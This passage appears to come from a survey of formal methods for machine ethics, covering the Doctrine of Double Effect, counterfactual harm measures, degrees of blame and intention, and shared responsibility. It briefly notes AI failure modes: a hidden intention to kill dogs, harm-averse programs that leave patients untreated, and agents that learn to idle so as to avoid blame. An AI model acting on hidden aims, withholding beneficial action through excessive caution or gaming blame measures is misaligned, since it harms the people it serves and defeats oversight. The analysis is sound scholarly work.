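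Pereira and Saptawijaya's Loop program already does something similar, because it tests what would have happened if the trolley had not hit the man, rather than if he had survived. If they had added the rule "man dies if trolley hits man" and prevented only his death, the trolley would still have stopped, so diverting it would have been permissible under the Doctrine of Double Effect. By the same reasoning, pushing a man off the footbridge would also have been permissible.

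Quinn's version can condemn acts that aren't wrong, such as summoning a juror, which deliberately involves her in a way that restricts her freedom. Quinn therefore applies the rule only to acts that would violate a right whatever the agent intended. McMahan replies with the case of a nephew who asks his rich uncle to go out in a storm and close the car windows, hoping that lightning will strike him. The request violates none of the uncle's rights, and it would be innocent without that hope. A program that checked only rights and causes could not tell the nephew's request from the same request made innocently.

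### HERA's list of intentions

A program can handle the nephew case by including the agent's intentions in its model. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes a software library that does this. A HERA model contains the possible actions, their consequences, equations linking them, and a number for how good or bad each action and consequence is. It also lists what the agent intends by each action. In this system, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first.

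An action is permissible under HERA's version of double effect if it meets five conditions:

1. The action itself is good or neutral.
2. The agent intends no bad consequence.
3. The agent intends at least one good consequence.
4. No bad consequence causes a good one.
5. The consequences are good on balance.

Only consequences that the action causes count towards these conditions.

Lindner and colleagues apply them to a care robot that wants Mr Smith to exercise. The robot tells him, falsely, that it will go to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. He believes the lie, exercises and becomes healthy. The model gives his false belief a value of -1 and his health a value of 5, so the lie does more good than harm. But he would not have exercised without the false belief, so the lie fails the fourth condition.

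That condition uses the same simple counterfactual as Pereira and Saptawijaya's test, so it cannot identify the deaths in the terror raid as a means when the war would have ended another way without the raid. HERA still forbids the raid. Because the war would have ended anyway, its end is not a consequence of the raid, so there is no benefit to outweigh the deaths, and the raid fails the third and fifth conditions. HERA does worse when the model separates dying from appearing dead. The raid then passes all five conditions if the programmer lists only the end of the war as intended, but fails the second if the programmer also lists the deaths.

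The same weakness appears in one of HERA's published examples. An overloaded boat is about to sink with four people aboard. If the crew throw the biggest person into the sea, the other three will survive. HERA's version of double effect permits throwing him overboard. Lindner and colleagues explain that this does not cause his death, by their definition of cause, because he would have drowned anyway.

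HERA would not protect a man who could have survived the sinking, although that explanation suggests it would. Suppose he is a strong swimmer who will die only if the crew throw him overboard, perhaps because they tie him up first. His death now counts as a consequence of the action, with a value of -1, but saving the others is worth 3. The boat stays afloat because it is lighter, not because he is dead, so his death does not cause their survival. HERA therefore still permits the crew to throw him overboard. This verdict depends on treating his death as separate from his removal, just as the terror bomber's defence depends on treating death as separate from the appearance of death.

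### A logic of intentions

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, object that ordinary logic programs cannot represent intentions properly. In ordinary logic, if two names refer to the same thing, either can always replace the other. Suppose Moe owns a knife, and a detective knows that the killer is the owner of the knife. Replacing "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" gives the conclusion that the detective knows Moe is the killer, which is false if the detective doesn't know whose knife it is. Intentions raise the same problem. In an example of McMahan's, a terror bomber intends to bomb the civilians in a city. His cousins are among them, but he doesn't know this, so he does not intend to bomb his cousins.

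Govindarajulu and Bringsjord block the faulty replacement by using a logic with operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires and intends. Their version of double effect requires that the action is not forbidden, that its net benefit exceeds a set threshold, that the agent intends some good effect and no bad one, and that no bad effect is a means to a good one.

One test for a means removes people and objects instead of events. The program deletes every statement that mentions anyone or anything involved in the bad effect, then checks whether the good effect still follows. In trials on the switch and footbridge cases, with two people in danger instead of five, the program permitted turning the switch and forbade pushing the man. Only the test for a means gave different results for the two cases.

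This test handles Bennett's objection well. If there were no civilians in the city, nobody would appear dead, terror would not spread and the war would go on. The terror raid therefore uses the civilians as a means, even if the program separates dying from appearing dead. In the tactical raid, the bombs would destroy the military target even if nobody lived nearby. The backup route is still a problem, because without civilians the ally would cut off the fuel. The program would then forbid the terror raid only if it had a record that the bomber intended the deaths.

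Removing people can also remove too much. Suppose a tablet makes a nursing home resident drowsy and then relieves her pain. Once the program deletes every statement about her, her relief no longer follows, so the test treats the drowsiness as a means, though it is only a side effect, and forbids the tablet. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their definition becomes unintuitive when both effects involve the same things. This would happen often in medicine, where the patient usually receives both the benefit and the harm.

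A program that uses intentions to judge actions must also know what those intentions are. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two driverless cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to kill them when it can. The doctrine permits only the other car's action, though the two cars behave identically. An observer who sees only a system's inputs and outputs cannot check its intentions, and asking the system means trusting it to answer honestly.

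Their trolley program avoids this problem because its intentions follow from its rules. The programmers state that the agent ought to save the two people and that it believes it ought to, and the logic derives that it intends to save them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord deny that one can always work out an agent's intentions from how much it values each outcome. Most people would value winning a million dollars, but few intend to win it, because they know how unlikely it is. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead derive intentions from both an agent's preferences and its beliefs.

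Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also propose the condition that the agent would rather not be in a situation that requires the harmful action. Their program leaves this condition out because checking it takes counterfactual reasoning, which they found too hard to automate. Even the conditions the program includes need specialised software to prove them, and *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) sketches an algorithm for part of that work.

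### How the methods handle the changed raids

Berreby and colleagues' program for the three experimental treatments looks for a chain of actual events leading from the harm to the benefit, without using counterfactuals. Sarmiento and Bourgne (2022) develop this approach further. An unused backup doesn't affect such a chain, but the chain disappears if the programmer separates dying from appearing dead. The table applies each method to the two changed versions of the terror raid, assuming that ending the war is worth more than the lives lost.

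| Method | The war has a backup route to its end | Dying is separate from appearing dead |
|---|---|---|
| Simple counterfactual (Pereira and Saptawijaya) | Permits | Permits |
| Counterfactual with actual facts held fixed (Halpern and Pearl's definition) | Forbids | Permits |
| Chain of actual events (Berreby and colleagues) | Forbids | Permits |
| HERA (Lindner and colleagues) | Forbids | Permits, unless the model lists the deaths as intended |
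| Removing the people involved (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord) | Permits, unless the program records the deaths as intended | Forbids |

A program could combine two of these methods by removing the civilians while holding fixed the fact that the fuel did not run out. It would then forbid both versions of the terror raid and still permit the tactical one. But it would still forbid the resident's painkiller.

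## How can a program measure the harm an action does?

The Doctrine of Double Effect also requires the good an action does to outweigh the harm, so a program that applies it needs a measure of that harm. In HERA, the programmer types in a value for each consequence. With a definition of harm, a program could instead calculate the amount of harm from a causal model.

Under the counterfactual comparative account, the most widely accepted definition of harm in philosophy, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it and benefits her if she would have been worse off without it. Richens and colleagues turned this account into a formula.

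The formula starts from an action a, the circumstances x that the action cannot affect (such as a patient's medical history) and the outcome y. The utility U is a number for how good the result is for the person. The default action, written ā, is the action against which the program compares a. In a drug trial, it might be giving no treatment. The harm is then

h(a, x, y) = the sum, over all outcomes y*, of P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)).

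Here y* is an outcome that the default action might have produced, and P is the probability that it would have done so, given what actually happened. The program finds this probability by abduction, intervention and prediction, as it did for the resident's night of pain. The "max" means that an outcome adds to the harm only if the person would have been better off with it. Swapping the two utilities gives the formula for benefit, b. To judge an action in advance, the program averages h and b over the action's possible outcomes to get the expected harm and benefit.

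### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. So 80% of patients recover with either treatment.

In the causal model, three independent features determine whether each patient survives. Half of patients are robust, meaning they would recover untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. A patient on treatment 1 dies only if she is resistant and not robust, and a patient on treatment 2 dies only if she is allergic.

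| Of every 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover, and would have recovered untreated | 50 | 40 |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 10 |

If recovery has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, the last row gives the expected harm, which is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. The second row gives the expected benefit, which is 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 2. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both.

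The two differences match because expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default, here 0.8 − 0.5. A program that maximises expected utility therefore lets each unit of benefit cancel a unit of harm, so it ranks the two treatments equally. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically favour treatment 1.

The formula also applies to a single patient once her outcome is known. If she dies on treatment 2, abduction shows that she was allergic but not whether she was robust, so the harm is 0.5. If she dies on treatment 1, she cannot have been robust, so the harm is 0.

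To make a program prefer treatment 1, Richens and colleagues replace the utility with a harm-penalized utility,

V = U − λh,

where λ is the program's harm aversion. If λ is 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Any λ above zero gives the same ranking. In general, the program accepts an extra unit of harm only if it brings more than 1 + λ units of extra benefit.

### Harm aversion and risk aversion

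Aversion to harm is different from aversion to risk. In another of the paper's examples, Alice has invested $80, with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any number up to 20, make a trade that is certain to add $10, or cancel the investment and give back her $80. The default is to leave the investment alone.

An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20. If Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000.

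A risk-averse assistant subtracts some multiple of the variance from the expected return. Suppose the multiple is 0.004. The variance of Alice's return is 100² = 10,000, so the clever trade scores 110 − 40 = 70. Cancelling scores 80 because it has no variance, and multiplying the investment scores at most 62.5. So the assistant cancels, which costs Alice $20 on average, although the trade would have left her $10 better off whatever the market did. No multiple makes this assistant choose the trade, because it counts the market's swings against the trade even though Alice would have faced them anyway.

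A harm-averse assistant never cancels the trade, because making it does no harm and pays more than cancelling. The twentyfold bet raises Alice's expected return by $1,900 and has an expected harm of about $158, so the assistant prefers the trade to the bet only if λ is about 12 or more. A mildly harm-averse assistant would still take the bet.

### Why a better reward does not solve the problem

Richens and colleagues prove that if a program's objective depends only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome, conditions can change so that the objective favours a needlessly harmful action. An action is needlessly harmful if another action would do less harm and be at least as good on average. The theorem covers ordinary rewards and human feedback. It assumes that the program has at least two alternatives to the default and that none of these actions is better than another regardless of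 the outcome. Giving the program a lower reward for deaths after treatment 2 than for deaths after treatment 1, as a designer might do to avoid counterfactuals, would therefore not work under all conditions.

The proof constructs two worlds with identical outcome statistics, which the two treatments can illustrate. The first world is the one in the table. In the second, the 20 patients who die on treatment 1 would all have recovered untreated, and the 20 who die on treatment 2 would all have died anyway. Half of untreated patients and 80% of treated patients recover in both worlds, so any score based on outcomes is the same in both. A score that favours treatment 1 is wrong in the second world, and one that favours treatment 2 is wrong in the first. Retraining does not help because the new data look like the old.

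A harm-averse program with the right causal model would choose correctly in both worlds. But it could not determine from outcome records which world it was in, so the model has to come from another source. The theorem shows that such a change in conditions is possible, not that it is likely.

### Choosing a drug dose

Richens and colleagues tried their method on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a published statistical model, based on several clinical trials, that predicts how much a given daily dose reduces a patient's symptoms. The default was no dose, so a patient suffered harm if her symptoms would have improved more without the drug.

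The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With λ set to 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the curve, small gains in effect came with large increases in harm. Lowering the dose enough to halve the expected harm reduced the effect by only 0.2%, and lowering it enough to cut the harm by 90% reduced the effect by 2%.

These percentages look less impressive next to the absolute amounts. With the parameters in the paper's appendix, the expected improvement at 19.3 mg is about 10.4 points on the symptom scale, and the expected harm is about 0.005 points. That is why λ had to be so large to lower the dose by 2 mg. The utility also covers only symptoms, so the harm leaves out side effects, which are often a doctor's main reason for lowering a dose.

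### Who chooses the default action?

Suppose Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs. He would have been better off with them, but few people would say that she harmed him. Richens and colleagues handle this case by making "no gift" the default action, so the harm of Alice's choice is zero. If Alice is a shop assistant and Bob has already paid, the default is to hand over the clubs, and keeping them harms him.

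The choice of default can also reverse a ranking. The same causal model gives these expected harms for the two treatments:

| Default action | Harm of no treatment | Harm of treatment 1 | Harm of treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0 |

The default action always has zero harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, consider this a serious flaw. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction, the doctor has clearly harmed her, yet the harm is zero if following the guidelines is the default. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a baseline, not a standard of good conduct. The baseline should be no drug when the question is whether the drug harmed the patient, and following the guidelines when the question is whether the doctor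 was negligent.

This reply works for someone investigating a case afterwards, who can make both comparisons. But a program that has to act needs a single score for each action, and Richens and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default.

In *Quantifying Harm*, a second 2022 paper, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern add that if the default is no treatment, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. They conclude that leaving patients untreated would then be preferable to treatment 2. This holds for a program that only minimises harm, but the harm-penalized utility also counts recoveries. Treatment 2 does four times as much good as harm, so a program that maximises this utility would use it whenever λ was below 3.

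### When somebody else would have done the same damage

Richens and colleagues take an example of preemption from the philosopher Ben Bradley. Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, but if she had not, Eve would have stolen them a moment later.

```
Eve steals the clubs     if Alice does not
Bob keeps the clubs      if neither steals them
```

Let Bob's utility be 1 if he keeps the clubs and 0 if he loses them, and let the default be that Alice does not steal.

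The simple formula replaces Alice's theft with the default. In that imagined case, Eve steals the clubs. Bob's utility is 0 in both the real and the imagined case, so the formula puts Alice's harm to him at 0.

**The path-dependent formula** of Richens and colleagues separates the direct effect of Alice's action on Bob from its effect through stopping Eve. To measure only the direct harm, the program keeps Eve as she actually was, not stealing. If Alice does not steal either, Bob keeps his clubs, so the harm is 1 − 0 = 1.

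**The causal definition** of Beckers and colleagues uses a default utility in place of a default action. An action harms a person if it meets two conditions:

1. The person's actual utility is below the default utility.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The program uses Halpern and Pearl's definition of "caused", which lets it hold any facts fixed as they actually were. Bob could expect to keep his own clubs, so the default utility is 1, and his actual utility of 0 is below it. If the program holds fixed the fact that Eve did not steal, Bob keeps the clubs when Alice leaves them alone, so Alice's theft caused the loss. To measure the harm, the program subtracts the actual utility from the default utility or the utility of the better outcome, whichever is lower. This gives 1 − 0 = 1. If several alternatives qualify, the program uses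 the largest result.

The path-dependent formula and the causal definition give the same answer here, but they differ in who decides what to hold fixed. Richens and colleagues leave this to the user, and give two cases to show why. In one, a thief takes $1 from Bob, which stops a second thief from taking $2. In the other, someone shoots Bob dead to spare him from being tortured to death. The two cases have the same equations, but most people would say the thief harmed Bob, and many would say the shooter did not. Richens and colleagues therefore count only the direct harm in the first case and the total harm in the second. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets a modeller tailor the result, and argue that the choice of paths needs a principled basis.

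Their own definition has a separate category for such cases. Suppose a driverless car meets a stationary car on a motorway and steers into the safety fence, which injures its passenger, Bob. If the car had done nothing, the crash would have injured him more severely. Under the definition, the car's action is harm but not "strict" harm, because the alternative was worse. Bob might reply that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered clear. If the model includes that option and he is right about his driving, the harm is strict. The definition shows that the dispute is about which actions were available, though it does not settle it.

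If the program can hold any fact fixed, it may also find harm where there seems to be none. Richens and colleagues describe a soldier drowning in a river while two enemy marksmen watch. The first will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second marksman kills the soldier. The officer could not have saved him. But if the program holds fixed the fact that the first marksman did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the causal definition implies that the officer harmed the soldier.

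Beckers and colleagues also compare each action with every alternative, which changes the figures for the two treatments. With recovery as the default utility, they find that treatment 2 harms 20% of patients, because it causes all the deaths among patients who receive it. Treatment 1 harms 16%, the patients who die on it but would have recovered on treatment 2. By the same reasoning, giving no treatment would harm 46%, so a hospital could no longer avoid doing harm by treating nobody. Richens and colleagues object that a drug does not harm patients just because another drug is more effective for them.

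Setting a default utility takes as much judgment as setting a default action. In the United States, a waiter who gets no tip receives less than he could expect, but in much of Europe he does not. Or suppose a patient is stable on medication, and surgery would probably cure her but carries a small risk of death. Minimising expected harm favours surgery if the default is full health, and medication if the default is her present condition.

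Adding up harm across people also depends on the choice of default. Beckers and colleagues argue that a hospital that refuses to kill a healthy visitor for his organs harms nobody, even if five patients die without transplants. Under their definition, this is true only if the default for the five is that they die of their illnesses.

### Can avoiding harm cost lives?

Treatment 1 does less harm than treatment 2, and no more patients die under it. If treatment 2 is the only one available, a program with λ set to 4 gives it a score of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, less than the 0.5 for no treatment. The program would leave patients untreated, and 50 in every 100 would die instead of 20. Sarvet and Stensrud make this objection in general terms in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023). They argue that when the outcome is death, a policy chosen by counterfactual harm will usually let more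 people die than one chosen by expected outcomes. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), a reply to supporters of the counterfactual approach, they argue that the two approaches always agree on whether a treatment is harmful if both use the same data.

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil illustrate the objection with Russian roulette. A player must choose between two guns, one that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. Suppose the first gun is the default, the two outcomes are independent, and λ is 1, so harm counts double. Among 42 players, switching to the second gun would save six who would otherwise have died and kill five who would otherwise have lived. The program scores the switch as 6 − 2 × 5 = −4, so it keeps the deadlier gun.

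Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that a harm-averse choice can look reasonable in another setting with the same numbers. Suppose a judge can release people before trial, in which case 1/6 of them are arrested again, or demand cash bail, which lowers the share to 1/7. Bail prevents some arrests but causes others, and the judge may think it worse for the state to cause an arrest than to fail to prevent one. They also prove that harm-averse preferences can satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, as long as the preferences rank options by both what happened and what would have happened under every alternative. This answers the charge that such preferences are incoherent, but it does not show that anyone should accept an extra death to avoid causing one.

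Sawant and Stensrud (2025) also make the charge of incoherence in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*. They imagine three ways of treating tuberculosis, with six possible outcomes ranked from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

| Treatment | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | Death (1) for 1/6 of patients, latent tuberculosis (4) for 5/6 |
| Strong antibiotics | Extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2) for 1/2, cure with side effects (5) for 1/2 |
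| Weak antibiotics | Multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3) for 5/6, cure without side effects (6) for 1/6 |

Strong antibiotics make at most half of patients worse off than no treatment would. Weak antibiotics make at most half worse off than strong ones would. But weak antibiotics make at least two-thirds worse off than no treatment would. A hospital that switched treatments whenever the switch helped at least as many patients as it harmed could go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment.

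The circle arises because the hospital counts patients but ignores how much better or worse off each one is, and because it changes the baseline after every switch. Richens and colleagues' formula takes the amount of harm into account, and with one fixed default it gives each action a single score, so its ranking cannot be circular. The default still strongly affects the choice. If the utilities of the six outcomes are the numbers 1 to 6, all three treatments average 3.5, and a harm-averse program would stay with whichever one was the default.

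### Putting the measure to use

Some applications have an obvious default. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies tools that give a human expert a set of possible answers to choose from. The default is the expert working alone, so the tool does harm when the expert gets an answer wrong with it but would have been right without it. The designer sets a maximum for the average harm, and the method searches for settings of the tool that stay below that maximum.

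*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures harm at each step of a longer task. It compares two actions and defines the harm rate as the share of people in a given situation who would do worse under the action that is better on average. This rate can be high even when the average gain is large, if people respond very differently. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* applies the measure to an AI's beliefs, and shows that an observer can use the AI's behaviour to estimate roughly how much harm the AI expects a decision to do relative to a baseline.

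Anthropic's guidance for Claude, part of which *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces, contains similar ideas without formulas. It says that Claude should weigh, among other things, the counterfactual impact of its actions, for example when a user asks for freely available information, and whether Claude would be the proximate cause of the harm. These two considerations can conflict in cases of preemption. If Claude deleted files that somebody else was about to delete, its counterfactual impact would be close to zero, but it would still be the proximate cause of the loss. The guidance leaves the weighing to Claude's judgment.

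## How can a program assign blame?

Harm depends on what an action did to someone, while blame also depends on what the agent believed when it acted, what else it could have done, and what drawbacks the alternatives had. The nursing home robot let the resident sleep on both a treatable night and a resistant one, but it harmed her only on the treatable night. At ten o'clock, it could not tell the two nights apart. Both times it accepted a 40% chance of pain when waking her would have cut the chance to 10%. If the robot deserves blame for her pain, it deserves the same amount on both nights.

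### Degree of blameworthiness

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner turn this idea into a formula. For one particular outcome, it compares the action the agent took with an alternative:

degree of blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N.

Here δ is how much more likely the action made the outcome than the alternative would have, or zero if the action did not make the outcome more likely. Costs include effort, time, distress and danger, and the extra cost is zero if the alternative would have had a lower cost. N is greater than the cost of any available action, and a larger N makes cost matter less. The program repeats the calculation for every alternative and keeps the highest result.

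Suppose a doctor gives a patient a drug that carries a 0.3 risk of death. An operation would have carried a risk of only 0.1 but kept the doctor up all night, which costs 4 points more. If N is 10, the doctor's degree of blameworthiness for the patient's death is

(0.3 − 0.1) × (10 − 4) / 10 = 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

A third option is to drive the patient through a storm to a specialist hospital, with a risk of 0.05 and an extra cost of 8. Comparing the drug with the drive gives 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, so the degree stays at 0.12. But if N were 100, the two comparisons would give 0.19 and 0.23, and the doctor would be most to blame for not driving. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that the weight given to cost is somewhat subjective.

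The cost term reduces an agent's blame for failing to make a great sacrifice. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, δ is 1, but the cost can bring Bob's blameworthiness close to zero. The formula also gives a separate degree of blameworthiness for each outcome. Suppose six people will die if an agent does nothing, and pulling a lever would give only the sixth person an 80% chance of survival. If pulling the lever has no cost, an agent who doesn't pull it has a degree of blameworthiness of 0.8 for the sixth death and 0 for each of the other five.

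An action can have a high degree of blame without being wrong. A bystander who diverts the trolley towards one man has a degree of 1 for that man's death, no matter how many people the diversion saves. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that others might call this responsibility rather than blame. They define intention separately and leave open how to combine it with the degree of blame.

### What the agent intended

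Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. To test this, a program fixes the outcome at the value the action would give it, then checks whether another action would then be at least as good for the agent.

Suppose the bystander at the switch wants as few deaths as possible. The program first fixes the death of the man on the side track, so that he dies whatever the bystander does. Turning the switch now leads to one death and doing nothing leads to six, so the bystander would still turn it. This makes the man's death a foreseen side effect. The program then fixes the survival of the five instead. Doing nothing now leads to no deaths and turning the switch leads to one, so the bystander would not turn it. The bystander therefore intended to save the five.

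Agents with two motives complicate the test. Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch. He wants both dead, and either death would be reason enough. Fixing one death would not stop him, so the simple test implies that he intended neither. Under the full definition, the program therefore looks for a set of outcomes that would remove his reason to act if it fixed all of them, but not if it left any out. Both deaths belong to this set, so he intended both.

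If an action has several possible outcomes, the agent intends only the best one. A surgeon who operates to cure a cancer patient does not intend the patient's death, even if the operation causes it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that "hopes" is a better word than "intends" when success is unlikely, as with a lottery ticket. This partly answers Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's objection that people value winning a million dollars without intending to win it.

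The definition doesn't solve the problem of closeness. In the Loop Case, if the model has one variable for the trolley hitting the man and another for his death, the agent intends the hit but not the death. If a single variable covers both, the agent intends the death.

The modeller also chooses which alternatives to consider. Suppose someone saves George instead of Tom and Jim because saving those two would ruin a new pair of shoes. If the only alternative in the model is doing nothing, the program finds an intention to save George but none to protect the shoes. It finds the second intention only if the modeller adds the option of saving Tom and Jim.

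### Sharing responsibility

When many people bring about an outcome together, sometimes none of them could have changed it alone. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) defines a degree of responsibility for such cases. It is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the agent's own action decisive. An agent that did not help cause the outcome gets 0.

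If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote decided the result. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each winning vote is already decisive, so k is 0 and each winning voter's degree is 1.

Chockler and Halpern account for an agent's beliefs by defining its degree of blame as the degree of responsibility it could expect before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one rifle holds a live bullet, but none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and alternative actions out of these measures, though they consider both necessary for moral questions.

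Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula compares an action with its alternatives, but it can give every member of a group zero blame for a harm they caused together. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) imagines two assassins who shoot the same victim, each certain that the other will shoot. Given that certainty, neither could expect to make the death less likely by not shooting, so both have a degree of blame of 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this result for agents who are certain that the outcome will happen anyway, but argue that such certainty is rarely reasonable.

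Beckers finds the result unacceptable and adds a second test. Agents who could not have made the outcome less likely are still responsible if they could have made it less likely that their own action would cause it. Each assassin could have done so by not shooting. The second test applies only when the first shows no difference, because reducing the chance of being the cause can make the outcome more likely. In one of Beckers's examples, an assassin makes an explosion certain by turning on a switch, but because of the wiring, this lowers the chance that his choice will count as its cause.

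A fishing fleet poses the same problem. If each crew expects the others to overfish, each has a low degree of blameworthiness for the collapse of the stock, although together they could have prevented it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest judging the fleet as a single agent and then dividing the blame. According to *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Friedenberg and Halpern later developed a version of this, using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory, to divide the blame.

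### Do people judge this way?

*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) tested an earlier version of the definition of intention on 100 people recruited online. They read trolley stories in which a man called Hank turns the switch. Each track held one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother, in 11 combinations. Participants said whether the action was permissible, whether Hank acted in order to kill the people on the side track, and whether he acted to spare the people on the main track. They also rated whether he valued all lives equally or only those of loved ones.

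An observer doesn't know what Hank wants, so the model infers it from his action by Bayesian reasoning. If he diverts the trolley from one stranger towards two, he probably wanted to kill the two. If the person he spares is his brother, love for his brother is a better explanation. To predict whether people would find the action permissible, the model gives a weight of 0.8 to the inferred intention to harm and 0.2 to the number of lives saved minus the number lost.

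The model's output had a correlation of 0.97 with the participants' average answers. A version with three adjustable settings instead of five reached 0.95. Both the model and the participants found the action more acceptable when it saved more people, and less acceptable when it killed the brother. But these correlations measure how well the model fit existing answers, not how well it would predict answers to new dilemmas. Averages can also hide large differences between people, like those in the fishing hook experiment.

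The evidence on responsibility is more mixed. Chockler (2016) reports in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the degree of responsibility matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility. But people also consider how predictable each agent was. Beckers discusses experiments by Kirfel and Lagnado in which two agents bring about an outcome. People assign more responsibility to the agent who acted typically when either action would have been enough, and to the agent who acted atypically when both actions were required. The degree of responsibility is the same for both agents in each case.

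Beckers's own measure matches the pattern in people's judgments because it accounts for what each agent could expect the other to do. If a reliable assassin and a hesitant one both shoot, the reliable one expected the other to hold back, and so expected their own choice to determine whether the victim died.

### Agents that act over time

Agents that work together for long periods affect one another's later choices, which makes their contributions harder to separate. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) measure how far a team falls short of the best result it could have achieved, then divide the shortfall among its members.

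A small invented case shows why assigning blame is difficult. Robot A can wait for a cart that robot B should bring, or carry one parcel on its own. If A waits and B brings the cart, they deliver ten parcels, but B never brings it.

A robot's Shapley value is the average improvement from correcting it, taken over both orders in which the two robots could be corrected. Suppose A waits, so the team delivers nothing. If the program corrects A first, A stops waiting and delivers one parcel. Correcting B as well raises the total to ten, so B's correction adds nine. If the program corrects B first, that correction adds all ten and correcting A adds nothing. A's share of the blame is therefore 0.5 and B's is 9.5.

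| | A waits | A carries one parcel |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall in parcels | 10 | 9 |
| Blame by Shapley value | A 0.5, B 9.5 | A 4.5, B 4.5 |
| Blame by average participation | A 2, B 5 | A 1.5, B 1.5 |

By carrying a parcel, A improves the team's result, but its Shapley blame rises from 0.5 to 4.5. An agent that wanted to avoid blame would learn to stand and wait. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can meet all four of these conditions:

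- It assigns exactly the whole shortfall.
- It blames equal contributors equally.
- It never blames an agent that contributed nothing.
- It never blames an agent more for doing better.

Their alternative, average participation, takes the improvement each possible group of agents could make, splits it equally among the members who contribute to it, and averages over the groups. In the example, A's blame falls when A does better, but the method assigns blame for only 7 of the 10 missing parcels in the first case and 3 of the 9 in the second.

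A program may also have to estimate how the agents behave. In that case, Triantafyllou and colleagues give each agent the lowest blame consistent with the evidence, so the program assigns less blame when it has less information. They follow William Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022), the same researchers consider single outcomes and find a fault in Halpern and Pearl's definition of cause. In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's water, and an assassin sees this and poisons the wine. If the program holds the assassin's choice fixed, the bodyguard could have saved the victim by putting the antidote in the wine, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of the death. But the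 assassin would then have poisoned the water instead. Under the researchers' own definition, only the assassin is to blame, because changing the assassin's action alone is enough to save the victim.

They also stop agents from reducing their responsibility by planning further wrongdoing. Suppose an assassin poisons the water and would otherwise have done so later. Two actions must change to save the victim, so extending Chockler and Halpern's measure to agents gives the assassin a degree of responsibility of only 1/2, while the revised measure gives 1. In a simulated card game, when faults in existing definitions of cause were corrected, the largest total change in the players' degrees of responsibility ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the method.

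*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) examines how a single decision leads to an outcome. In one simulation, a clinician follows an AI's advice at step 10 of treating a patient for sepsis, and the treatment later fails. Overriding the advice would have given an 82% chance of success. About 46% of the effect of overriding it comes from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and the rest comes from the change in the patient's condition.

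### Teams of language models

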